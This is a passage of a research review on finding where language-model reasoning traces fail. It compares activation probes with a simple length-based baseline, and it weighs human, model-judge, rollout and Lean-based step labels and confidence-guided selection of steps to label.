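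A probe can even predict failure before anything has gone wrong. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on complete traces from a 3-billion-parameter model. On 89 test traces, its AUC was 0.79 after the first step and 0.80 at the end, while a classifier that used only the text of the first step scored 0.59. On 18 problems with both right and wrong attempts, the wrong attempts had a higher average error score (0.48 against 0.28), so problem difficulty doesn't explain all of the probe's accuracy. But the same check found no such difference for a distilled reasoning model. Because the probe was about as accurate after the first step as after the last, most of what it detected was there before any later step could fail, which gives little reason to expect a drop in confidence at the step that failed.

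The probe of Subhnil and colleagues also misses some kinds of failure more than others. If a wrong trace counts as missed when the probe gives it at least a 50% chance of being correct, the probe missed 81% of the 8B model's single-step failures, 80% of its capability gaps and 47% of its near misses. The probe could miss this many failures and still be well calibrated overall because only about 17% of the 8B model's traces were wrong. It does worst on single-step failures, where finding the step would help most, and best on near misses, where trying again has a good chance of working.

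One possible explanation is that after a single-step failure, the model follows a wrong line of reasoning to the end without hesitation, so the trace ends much like a correct one. The team did not test this. They checked whether trace length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the best reachable value at the start could explain the gap between single-step failures and near misses. With these held constant, a gap of 12.5 percentage points remained for the 8B model but only 3.7 for the 4B model.

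The order also depends on how the probe is trained. A second probe used the same activations but was trained on rollout success rates for wrong traces. For the 8B model, the first probe scored a random single-step failure higher than a random near miss 76% of the time, while the second did so 40% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues think the second ordering comes from the training target, because a near miss by definition still has a success rate above 0.1 at its last measured prefix. The probes also differed in other parts of their design, so the training target may not be the only cause.

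Before looking for a failing step, it would help to know whether the solution failed at a single step or because of a capability gap. The team tried to distinguish the two using transcoders, which are sparse approximations of parts of the model's layers. For the 8B model, a classifier on transcoder activations had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best method without activations. The improvement is modest, and the classifier applies only after the trace has ended and someone knows that the answer is wrong.

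### The length rule

Failing steps tend to come late. In the median single-step failure, the failing step was 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. This suggests a very simple rule. For a trace with L steps, guess

t = round(f · (L − 1))

where f is one number, fitted on other problems. The rule uses nothing about the trace except its length. Subhnil and colleagues compared it with several probes, counting a prediction as correct if it fell within two steps of the failing step. These are generous windows, because each step contains at least 400 tokens.

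| Model | Probe | Probe correct | Length rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Trained to predict the failing step | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 4B | Same design, tested on a separate set of rollouts | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| 4B | Trained on rollout success rates | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| 4B | Trained on final answers, picks the largest drop | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| 8B | Trained on rollout success rates | 42.9% | 50.3% |

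No single probe beat the length rule. Even the probe trained to predict the failing step, which had the completed trace and nearly 9,000 labelled examples, did worse than the rule in all ten runs.

The fourth row is closest to the proposal of using confidence shifts, because it picks the step where the probe's estimate of success falls most. It did much worse than a guess based on length. Even perfect estimates would sometimes fail this test, since the largest drop can be far from where they cross the 0.1 threshold. But confidence also differed little between the failing step and other steps. In the 8B model's traces, the final-answer probe's prediction was 3.5 percentage points lower at the failing step than at other steps, and only 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar position. For the 4B model, the team detected no difference from steps in a similar position.

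There is some evidence that the activations contain more information than these scores reflect. When the team averaged five probes trained to predict the failing step, the combination beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0) under one of two ways of weighting the failure types during training. Under the other, the gain was 1.7 points and the interval included zero. This is at best weak evidence, because the gain is small and depends on a weighting choice that has little to do with the question.

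A search that used rollouts instead of a probe came within two steps of the failing step in 80.4% of cases, checking an average of only 6.6 prefixes per trace. But the team replayed this search on the same stored rollouts they had used to define the failing steps, so any sampling error affected the search and the labels in the same way. The 80.4% shows that a search can skip many prefixes and still usually land within two steps of the label. It can't be compared with the probes' scores, because the probes had no access to those rollouts.

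### How much the test can show

Noise in the labels limits how well any probe could score. Subhnil and colleagues compared labels from 8 and 16 rollouts per prefix with reference labels based on more rollouts. Agreement was 64% with 8 rollouts and 75% with 16. Two separate sets of rollouts shared 815 traces, and 84 of these were labeled as a single-step failure in one set but as a different type of failure in the other.

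The noise may also favour the length rule. Suppose an error cuts the true chance of success to 0.05, and it stays there for five measured prefixes. With 8 rollouts per prefix, a single success gives a rate of 0.125, which is above the threshold. The label falls on the right step only if all 40 rollouts fail, which has about a 13% chance of happening. Otherwise, a success moves the label to a later step or turns the trace into a near miss. The team remeasured some prefixes with 16 rollouts, where one success isn't enough to pass the threshold, and this should correct some of the labels. Still, some failing steps may be labelled late by chance, and a rule that always predicts a late step would be scored as correct on them.

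A second problem is that a padding error caused the team to read each activation from up to 512 tokens before the intended position. For about half the traces, the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier step. The team did not repeat the experiments with corrected positions. They think label noise matters more, but a misplaced reading could easily hide a signal that appears only at the end of a step.

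All the results also come from one family of models on hard mathematics, and the team tested only one probe on this task for the 8B model. The study is good evidence that these probes don't find the failing step in practice, but much weaker evidence that the activations contain no information about which step failed.

### What a probe learns from final answers

Like STEP, the final-answer probe learns from labels that are the same for every step in a trace. Subhnil and colleagues prove that the probe with the lowest possible loss would output

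c_t = P(final answer is correct | h_1, …, h_t)

where h_1 to h_t are the activations it has received so far. If the activations keep everything in the prefix that affects the outcome, this equals V_t, and the ideal probe would fall wherever V_t falls.

A real probe can reduce its loss considerably without locating the faulty step. If it detects that a problem is hard and gives every step a low score, it will usually be right about the final answer, and the labels don't identify which step was at fault. Jia and colleagues saw an extreme form of this in a preliminary experiment. They trained a PRM to score how likely each prefix was to contain an error, and used the highest score in a trace to predict whether its final answer was wrong. The model soon gave meaningful scores only at the last prefix and a trivial value everywhere else, because the last prefix contains the whole solution and was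 enough to judge the answer.

Even a perfect reading of V_t would not always identify the failing step while the model is still writing, because the failing step depends on V*_t, which includes values from later steps. In the example, the two versions are identical through step 4, so the model's activations are identical too, but V*_4 is 0.05 in the first and 0.90 in the second. Any probe applied to only the first four steps must give the same output for both, so it is wrong about at least one.

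Subhnil and colleagues state the general result that a function of the prefix can recover V*_t exactly only if V*_t has no variance once the prefix is fixed. Otherwise, the function can at best estimate the average. They didn't measure that variance, so it is unclear how often this matters. The result also can't explain why the probe trained on failing steps did worse than the length rule, because that probe had the completed trace, and the values at every step determine the failing step.

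### Finding the first invalid step

Local validity doesn't depend on later steps, so a probe that looks for the first invalid step avoids this problem altogether.

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, treat the activations as a path and look for a sudden departure from the path that correct reasoning usually takes. They built a "teacher" that measures each trace relative to its own correct steps. The teacher needs labels for those steps, so it can't be used on a new solution. They then trained a "student" to reproduce the teacher's scores from the activations of the whole trace, without labels.

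The student found the first error 92.9% of the time on solutions from PRM800K. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with labelled first errors, it scored only 34.4%, while a simple method based on next-word entropy scored 46.3%. The teacher scored 68.7% there, which suggests that the activations contain a signal the student didn't learn to extract.

The PRM800K result may depend on step position rather than reasoning. The dataset's labels stop at the first error, and if the test solutions end there too, a method that reads the whole trace could do well by choosing the last step. The paper includes no position-based baseline, so this possibility can't be ruled out. The student also did badly outside its training data. Its accuracy on PRM800K fell to 9.7% when that dataset was left out of training, and it fell from about 75% to between 27% and 35% when the activations came from a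 different model.

Alvarez and Baheri prove that their approach will probably find the first error if that error causes a larger departure than any correct step before it. This guarantee doesn't apply if the activations at a wrong step look like those at a correct one. That matters for confident mistakes, where a model may process a false statement just as it would a true one.

Jia and colleagues took a different route and trained a whole language model as a PRM. After the failure of their first attempt, they replaced the maximum with a weighted average of the error scores p_t:

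prediction = Σ_t w_t · p_t, where w_t = exp(p_t / α) / Σ_j exp(p_j / α)

Prefixes with higher error scores get more weight, but every prefix gets some, so the early ones still affect the result. A small α brings the weighted average close to the maximum, and a large α brings it close to the plain average. For error scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the maximum is 0.9, the plain average is 0.58, and the weighted average with α = 1 is 0.72.

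On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter version had an average F1 score of 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the best alternative trained without human step labels. F1 here combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on solutions that don't. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the two scores were 37.6 and 30.9. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 65.7 on grade-school problems but only 19.9 on the hardest set.

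This is encouraging for a method that uses only final answers, though the method still trails PRMs trained on human labels. Its training target provably leads to correct step labels when α is small enough, but the main tests used α = 1, where no prefix can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. The proof also assumes that a trace is correct only if every step is valid, but models sometimes reach the right answer by flawed reasoning.

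None of these scores can be compared directly with the length rule's 47%, because ProcessBench requires the exact step and includes solutions without errors, while Subhnil and colleagues allow a margin of two long steps and test only single-step failures. A method that found every invalid step would still miss many failing steps, as the sign error in the example shows.

### Choosing where to intervene

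Repairing a failed solution may not require knowing exactly where it failed. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) used output probabilities from failed traces to choose a remedy for each problem. They compared each trained model with an earlier version of itself, and measured how widely the two models' predictions differed across a trace, how concentrated the differences were, and how uncertain the trained model was at the worst point. Depending on these measurements, they made the model's choices more random at one point or mixed in the earlier version's predictions, either at one point or throughout.

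The method raised the success rate from 16.3% to 28.5% on problems where trying again usually failed and another remedy worked better. But these made up only 37% of failed problems, and the team identified them from the results of the remedies. Across all failed problems, the method did no better than trying again, because its success rate was about 7 percentage points lower on the rest.

Choosing where to make the change mattered less than deciding whether to make one. Mixing in the earlier model's predictions at a point of strong disagreement gave results 6.9 percentage points worse than doing so at a random point for Qwen3 models, 11.4 points better for a distilled DeepSeek model, and about the same for a Phi-4 model. All of these models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

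Another option is to learn useful restart points directly. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small network on the activations of a separate 600-million-parameter model. The network chose where to cut a failed trace and was rewarded if the model that produced the trace reached the right answer from there. After each cut, the system added a new user message asking that model to resolve the problem concisely. Average accuracy across four models and six sets of mathematics problems rose from 37.1% to 55.3%.

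This training compares different cuts in the same trace, so the difficulty of the problem can't explain which cut scores best. But the choice of position doesn't explain all of the gain. The same instruction was far less effective when the team inserted it into the model's own reasoning. The models also had a fixed token limit, so a request to be concise may have helped some of them finish in time.

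Starting again may often work as well as continuing from a partial solution. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compares continuing from a model's own partial trace with making a fresh attempt, using the same total number of tokens. Within that total, fresh attempts could almost always reach the states that follow sharp transitions in a trace. If this holds widely, finding the failing step would save few tokens when the only aim is a correct answer, though it could still help a reviewer who wants to know what went wrong.

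## What do human step labels record that confidence does not?

A human step label records whether a step is sound, judged independently of the model. A confidence reading comes from the model, so it may not change when the model confidently writes something false. Human labels are therefore useful for checking confidence shifts. But they are expensive, annotators often disagree, and a label on a sound step doesn't show whether the step mattered.

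### How people label steps

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues asked people to rate each step in solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and reasonable, and a negative one is incorrect or unreasonable. Neutral is for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid, and users of the data can count these as good or bad. The training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

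Stopping the labeling at the first incorrect step kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple, because the step labels then added only the location of that mistake. It also limited the labelers' work, because anyone checking a solution without an answer key has to look for its first mistake anyway.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" selected "convincing" wrong answers for human labeling instead of random solutions, because obvious errors teach a reward model little. These were solutions that the best process reward model (PRM) so far rated highly but that ended in the wrong answer. The PRM must have scored at least one step in each of them incorrectly, unless the automatic grader had marked a correct answer wrong. This is an early case of using a model's scores to direct human attention, though the scores came from the reward model rather than the model that wrote the solutions, and they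 were used to select whole solutions rather than individual steps.

In the main test, each reward model chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, the outcome model for 72.4%, and majority voting for 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. These 2023 results did much to establish the value of human step labels, although the models are now far out of date.

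*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 3,400 human-labeled solutions to math problems, from grade-school to Olympiad level. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise looked for the earliest error in each. Errors included wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications that affect the solution's validity. Annotators stopped at the first error because labels for later steps would be debatable, as with the steps after the sign error in the earlier algebra example.

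### Soundness and effect on the outcome

A step label can represent the step's local correctness or its expected contribution to the final answer, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey. The table gives an example of each combination, using the earlier base-16 and algebra problems with invented continuation values.

| | Changes the outcome | Hardly changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Pivotal: "Let me check by converting to decimal" makes the model reconsider its first answer. V rises from 0.40 to 0.88. | Inconsequential: "3(x − 2) = 3x − 6" is routine. V goes from 0.80 to 0.82. |
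| Invalid | Fatal: "−2(x − 5) = −2x − 10", from a model that rarely checks its work. V falls from 0.82 to 0.15. | Later repaired: the same line, from a model that always substitutes its answer back into the equation. V goes from 0.82 to 0.81. |

Human labels differ between the rows, since the sign error gets a negative label in both bottom cells, whichever model continues from it. Rollout results differ only between the columns, and so would the output of a probe that predicted success perfectly.

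The two kinds of label can also conflict over a step that is valid but makes the model less likely to succeed. Suppose the task is to factor x⁴ + 4 into polynomials with integer coefficients, and the model writes, "Any rational root would give a linear factor, so I'll test ±1, ±2 and ±4." This is true and sensible, but none of those numbers is a root. If the model then often concludes that the polynomial can't be factored, missing (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2), its chance of success might drop from 0.70 to 0.25 at this step. Resampling would flag the step even though a person checking its validity would pass it.

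Some labelling instructions blur this distinction. In *VersaPRM* (2025), a step can be good even if it leads in the wrong direction, as long as the approach is logical. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) used a broader definition of a significant error, which includes any step the solver must revise to reach the correct solution. An annotator could reject the search for rational roots under this definition, but would first have to predict whether the solver will think of trying quadratic factors. That prediction is a judgement about the solver's abilities, which rollouts can measure more directly.

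The drop in V is useful for training because it shows that this model would do better with another approach, but an overseer who wants to know whether the reasoning is true has no reason to reject the step.

### Comparing labels from people, models and rollouts

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by training the same 7-billion-parameter model as a PRM on each. The first set came from rollouts, using Math-Shepherd's method with eight completions per step. For the second set, a 72-billion-parameter language model judged every step of the same solutions. The third set was the human labels from PRM800K.

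| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (ProcessBench F1) | Choosing among 8 solutions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and used the least data. The judge and rollout labels can be compared directly because they cover the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions and follow much the same convention as ProcessBench, which may account for some of their lead. Still, the PRM trained on them did best on the Olympiad-level problems, which are harder than anything in PRM800K. Rollout labels did best only on grade-school problems.

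The order reverses in the last column, but those scores differ by only one point, and a plain majority vote scored higher than all three, at 66.2%. That test also counts only final answers, so a PRM is penalized for correctly rejecting a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer. This makes the test a poor measure of whether a PRM can judge steps.

The team then combined the two automatic sources, keeping a solution only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was. This kept about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. The final PRMs, which used this filter, scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. Both scores are far above the 56.5 from human labels, although the final PRMs drew on a much larger pool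 of solutions.

Like *Athena*'s filter, this filter discards many errors that a model can repair, because the judge rejects the step while the rollouts pass it. This is a reasonable way to get reliable labels, but it would remove most of the interesting cases from a study of pivotal steps.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s and gets 1/4. The answer is correct, nearly every rollout from that point would be correct, and the model's confidence in 1/4 would probably be high. The method is invalid, but a labeler would catch that only by judging the step itself.

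Solutions to difficult math problems often contain a faulty step even when the final answer is correct. Among the ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues report that annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% on grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of Olympiad-level problems. These rates shouldn't be applied to current models, because the solutions came from open models of 2024 and the team balanced the sample across stronger and weaker ones. The increase with difficulty is more informative, and it matches what *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found as problems required more operations.

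Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on these cases alone. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found the faulty step in 3.8% of them, and one trained on PRM800K's human labels found it in 38.2%. This is the clearest evidence that human labels carry information that the chance of success does not. But the PRM trained on human labels still missed most of the cases, and the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on filtered labels found the faulty step in 53.9%, even though the filter removes many examples of this kind. Training on clear errors therefore seems to help a model recognise less clear ones.

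Human labels are also useful because they don't depend on what the model has learned. If a model has learned a false theorem, its confidence won't fall when it applies the theorem, and neither will the confidence of a similar model used as a judge, but a person who knows the theorem is false can mark the step wrong. Labels are most independent when annotators judge each step on its merits, but the annotators for both ProcessBench and the earlier study by Uesato and colleagues could see a reference solution.

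Knowing the answer can bias a judge. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) found that a language model with access to the reference answer tended to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound ones when it was wrong. A PRM trained on that model's labels scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 67.5 for one trained on a majority vote of 16 judgements made without the answer. The difference is small, and people may be less susceptible than models, but this bias would make step labels more like outcome labels.

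### The latest scores

The best scores on ProcessBench are now in the mid-80s and have become harder to interpret. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested several leading models in October 2026. They also trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, as verifiers, one on PRM800K and the other on labels based on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. To get those labels, they had a language model write each step of a proof both in words and in Lean, then labeled the step in words by whether its Lean version passed the check.

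The table also gives scores on *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of solutions to recent Olympiad and university competition problems, most of which have no short final answer. Human experts labelled its 1,860 steps under a strict rule that counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake or on a claim without enough support. Each Hard2Verify score is the average of a verifier's accuracy on correct solutions and on flawed ones.

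| Verifier | ProcessBench (F1) | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 74.3 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on human labels | 83.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on Lean-based labels | 74.9 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 |

The small model trained on human labels beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ProcessBench but scored more than 20 points lower on Hard2Verify. It is very unlikely to be better at mathematics, so it probably learned what annotators of short solutions usually count as an error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also suspect that labelling conventions explain most of the gap between their two trained verifiers on ProcessBench, though they haven't tested this directly. Their Lean-based labels mark the first step that lacks justification, while ProcessBench ignores a missing justification unless it makes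 the solution invalid.

OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench in 2024, higher than any of these 2026 models, although the prompts were different. This is another sign that ProcessBench no longer measures the ability of the strongest models well. Many of their remaining "mistakes" may therefore be disagreements over what counts as an error, or faults in the labels.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, reached 75.8 in November with a small PRM of 14 billion parameters. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low score for a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this task. Older PRMs do badly on harder material. The 72-billion-parameter PRM that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 when Pandit and colleagues tested it on the same task in Hard2Verify.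 The weaker verifiers in their tests marked nearly every step as correct.

### Expense and disagreement

Hard2Verify took over 500 hours of human work for 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. At that rate, labelling 75,000 solutions, the number in PRM800K, would take nearly 190,000 hours. Automatic labels take much less human work and are sometimes close in quality. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels, and agreed with their model's majority vote on 89% of them.

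Even expert annotators often disagree. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators and, when needed, added one or two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, almost all because no three annotators agreed. The first three agreed on about two-thirds of the remaining solutions, or roughly 46% of all those labelled. Agreement was much less common on solutions with errors. Among the solutions kept from the most difficult set, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of those without an error and 47.8% of those with one.

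This standard is strict because it counts two people as disagreeing if they both see that a solution is wrong but choose neighbouring steps. But the purpose of a step label is to locate the error. If experts differ over where the first error is, a confidence signal that is one step away from the labelled error may not be meaningfully wrong.

Simpler judgements also become less consistent as the material gets harder. In *MathDebugger* (2025), two annotators judged whether synthetic questions and answers were correct. Their agreement (measured by kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was at least 0.87 on simple items but as low as 0.72 on challenging ones. Discarding disputed items makes a dataset more reliable but removes many of the cases where reviewers most need help.

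### Traces that revise themselves

Labelling steps only up to the first error works well for short solutions, such as those in ProcessBench, which average between five and nine steps. But a reasoning model may make an error early, correct it, and continue for another hundred sentences. A first-error label would leave everything after the error unlabelled, including the correction.

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) extends the labels past the first error. Under its rule of "error cessation", a step counts as correct if it corrects an earlier mistake or starts a new, error-free approach, but not if it builds on the mistake. In the algebra example, the step "wait, that should be +10" would be labeled correct. This makes the labels much more useful for long traces, but annotators have to track which earlier claims the model still relies on.

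Labelers may also have to read the later steps before judging an earlier one. According to *GPRM*, judges that see only the steps so far often mistake a useful detour for the first error. In its tests, such a judge chose the wrong step in 37.6% of cases, and showing it the later steps reduced this to 15.7%. Later steps can also show that an earlier one was wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instructs a language model to mark a step as incorrect if the trace later corrects a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. That rule puts a repaired error in the "invalid" row of the table, whereas rollout labels would miss it.

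Both uses of later text are sensible, but they make it easier for the outcome to influence the label. A judge who sees a strange step lead to a correct answer may conclude that the step was fine.

### Mathematics beyond the annotators

Human labels depend on how well the annotators understand the problem. The annotators for ProcessBench told Zheng and colleagues that they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, which made them slower and less accurate, so the team gave them reference solutions. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the solutions they discarded may have been too hard for the annotators to judge.

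AI systems now solve some open problems, which have no reference solutions. An overseer can still measure a model's confidence as it writes a new proof, but this shows only where the confidence changed, and the model could be wrong throughout. To check such a proof, the overseer needs a standard of validity that depends on neither the model's confidence nor a person's ability to follow the argument.

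Formal checking comes closest to replacing human step labels. The verifier trained on Lean-based labels beat the one trained on human labels by nearly 10 points on Hard2Verify, and it needed no human annotation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that some of that advantage may come from training on proofs rather than short solutions. The labels also depend on how accurately each step is translated into Lean. When Claude Opus 5 audited a sample of 47 proofs that the method had labelled incorrect, it found a mathematical error in only 27. The team then removed every proof whose first failure seemed to come from the translation, but in the two largest categories they kept, Claude had judged 26 of 60 rejected steps to be sound.

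## How can confidence shifts decide which steps to label or check?

Confidence works best for choosing which steps to check, leaving the judgment of those steps to something else, such as rollouts, a stronger model or a person. Reported savings on labelling with this approach range from about 30% to 65%. However, most of these methods use a model's uncertainty at a given point rather than *changes* in its confidence. Some also use the uncertainty of the PRM rather than that of the model that wrote the solution.

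*AutoPSV* instead used the score itself as the label. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) also does this, labeling the steps of 80,000 solutions with a score computed from a model's own probabilities, without rollouts. This takes much less compute, but every error in the score becomes an error in the training data.

### Step boundaries at uncertain tokens

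A PRM needs a label for each step, so fewer, better-placed step boundaries reduce the labelling needed. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) start a new step wherever the entropy of the next token exceeds 1.0. At each of these points, their EDU-PRM method branches on the two most likely tokens, then continues each branch with the most likely token until the next uncertain point. This produces a tree of solutions, and the method labels each step using the final answers of the branches that contain it.

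The 72-billion-parameter EDU-PRM judged whether solutions were correct better than two PRMs trained on the same problems with more conventional steps. It also roughly matched a leading PRM while using, according to the paper, 1.5% as much training data. That figure presumably counts problems, because the 7,500 problems produced about 1.42 million training instances. The saving is clearer when the method generates solutions, since branching at uncertain tokens reached 57.4% accuracy on MATH with an average of 2,988 tokens, while ordinary sampling needed 4,338 to reach 57.2%.

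*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts step boundaries at the 2% of tokens with the lowest probability and runs 8 rollouts from each step. These boundaries divided programming solutions into an average of 5.69 steps, compared with an average of 14.4 lines of code. On mathematics, labelling took less than 70% of the resources used by either of two rival methods. But one rival used 16 rollouts per step and the other used several models, so the boundaries may account for only part of that reduction.

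It is also unclear whether uncertain tokens are good places to judge the reasoning. Liu and colleagues had two versions of their PRM choose among 64 solutions to grade-school problems. Scoring at low-confidence positions gave 90.5% accuracy with one version and 85.8% with the other, compared with 90.2% and 87.0% when scoring at five random positions. In EDU-PRM, most branches occurred at words like "then", "if" and "so", where the choice of word may not affect the answer. Splitting at every high-entropy token can also make the steps too short, so *Believe Your Model* (2026) set a minimum step length of 200.

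The results for code are more encouraging. About 80% of the low-confidence tokens were in comments, which made up only 19% of the text. Of those tokens, 91% were in comments that planned the next lines. This fits the resampling evidence that planning often changes the outcome.

### Solutions worth labelling

Uncertainty can also be used to choose whole solutions to label. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, built ActPRM, a PRM with many output heads on one shared model. Each head predicts whether a step is correct. If, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average prediction is less than 95% sure or the heads disagree by more than a small threshold, a stronger reasoning model labels the whole solution. Otherwise the solution isn't labelled or used to train the PRM.

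With a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM used half the labels and matched the ProcessBench score from labelling everything (an F1 of 67.3). Random selection with the same number of labels scored 3.3 points lower. This is strong evidence that selective labelling works, because both methods used the same pool and the same labeller. The team then applied ActPRM to 1.06 million new solutions and labelled only 563,030 of them, leaving 47% unlabelled.

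However, ActPRM's uncertainty identifies steps that are hard for the *PRM* to judge. The model that wrote the solution may have been confident at those steps, and a pivotal step may be easy for the PRM to judge. ActPRM is therefore a good way to choose training data for a PRM, but it may not find the steps that changed an outcome.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a PRM to predict a distribution over a prefix's chance of success, which provides both an estimate and a measure of its reliability. One could then run rollouts from the prefixes with the least reliable estimates.

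### Steps where uncertainty rises

In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) use uncertainty to choose which solutions to label and which steps to check first. They select the solutions with the highest uncertainty, both right and wrong. In each wrong solution, they rank the steps by how much uncertainty rises from the previous step, then run rollouts from the top-ranked step. If the rollouts do worse than a threshold based on the question alone, they label that step and every later step as wrong, and every earlier step as correct. Otherwise, they try the next step in the ranking.

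On the same 1,500 solutions, this method took 52% fewer step checks and 40% fewer tokens than a binary search for the first error. The resulting PRM scored 40.3 on ProcessBench, against 40.7 with labels from the binary search and 23.5 with error positions chosen at random. The random version doesn't seem to have used rollouts to check its positions, though, so the gap between 40.3 and 23.5 may come from the rollouts rather than the ranking.

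There is also a problem with the uncertainty measure. For a step of n tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_n, the paper's formula amounts to

u = −Σ_i z_i · log z_i, where z_i = p_i / Σ_j p_j

If the model is certain of all n tokens in a step, each z_i is 1/n and u is log n, so u is 2.30 for ten tokens and 3.40 for thirty. If the model gives one of the ten tokens a probability of only 0.1, u falls to 2.23, even though the model is less certain. Taken literally, the formula mostly measures step length, and a "rise in uncertainty" may just be a long step after a short one.

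The search tested only 1.3 to 1.5 steps per solution on average, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that uncertainty locates errors well. But testing steps in random order could take about as few tries, because later steps usually fail the test too once a solution has gone wrong. If the chance of success collapses 30% of the way through, random order would take about 1.4 tries. The search can also place the first error too late. In the algebra example, confidence in the wrong answer, 26, rises most at step 4. Rollouts from there would mostly fail, so the search would stop and label the sign error at step 3 as correct.

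Running rollouts from just before and just after a flagged step can help check whether the error is there. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a PRM to score every prefix and flags the step where the score drops most. If rollouts succeed from before that step but fail from after it, the method keeps the flagged position. If they fail from both prefixes, the error must have come earlier, so the method also marks the preceding step as wrong. It doesn't search further back, so an error several steps earlier would still get the wrong label.

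In a test with a half-billion-parameter model on short problems, this method used between a third and a half of the compute needed to run rollouts from every step. It tests only two prefixes however long the solution is, so the saving could be much larger on long traces if the PRM can still find roughly the right place. The shift it uses is in the PRM's score, not in the confidence of the model that wrote the solution. It made errors least often when the PRM and the reasoning model came from the same round of training, so the scan may need updating as the model changes.

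### A two-stage procedure

These methods suggest a procedure for long traces. Researchers can measure the model's confidence after every step, find the largest shifts, and run rollouts around them to test whether the chance of success or the distribution of answers changed there. People can then judge the cases that remain unclear.

For the earlier 144-sentence trace, running 100 rollouts from each of the 145 prefixes (counting the question alone as one) took about 30 million tokens. Running them from only 20 prefixes would take 4.2 million, or 86% less, and a scan by forced answering would add very few tokens.

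Each step needs a measurement before and after it, so twenty prefixes could cover ten isolated steps. But forced answers tend to lag, so it makes more sense to check each flagged step together with the three before it. Each of these four-step windows takes five prefixes, so twenty prefixes cover four windows, or 16 of the 144 sentences.

The saved tokens could also be used to make the measurements more accurate. Using the original 30 million tokens on 20 prefixes would allow 725 rollouts at each. Where the chance of success is 0.5, this would cut the standard error of a step's contribution from 0.07 to 0.026. Testing fewer sentences would also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example with 8 rollouts per prefix, testing 16 sentences instead of 144 would produce about one false alarm instead of 11.

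More rollouts can settle a noisy measurement, so sending those cases to people would waste their time. Human judgement is more useful when rollouts and a model judge disagree, meaning that the chance of success falls after a step the judge accepts or stays high after a step the judge rejects. The filters in *Athena* and similar methods discard many such cases. At Hard2Verify's rate of 16 minutes per step, labelling four steps would take about an hour, and labelling all 144 would take about 38 hours. The real saving would be smaller, because a reviewer has to read much of the trace to understand the four steps.

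Escalation can also happen between models. In *ConfSpec* (2026), a small model verifies most reasoning steps, and a large model handles the few where the small model's confidence is low.

### What the scan misses

The saving depends heavily on recall, the share of pivotal steps that the scan finds. Suppose each 144-sentence trace has five pivotal steps and rollouts identify every pivotal step they cover.

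| Method | Recall | Pivotal steps found per trace | Prefixes tested per pivotal step found |
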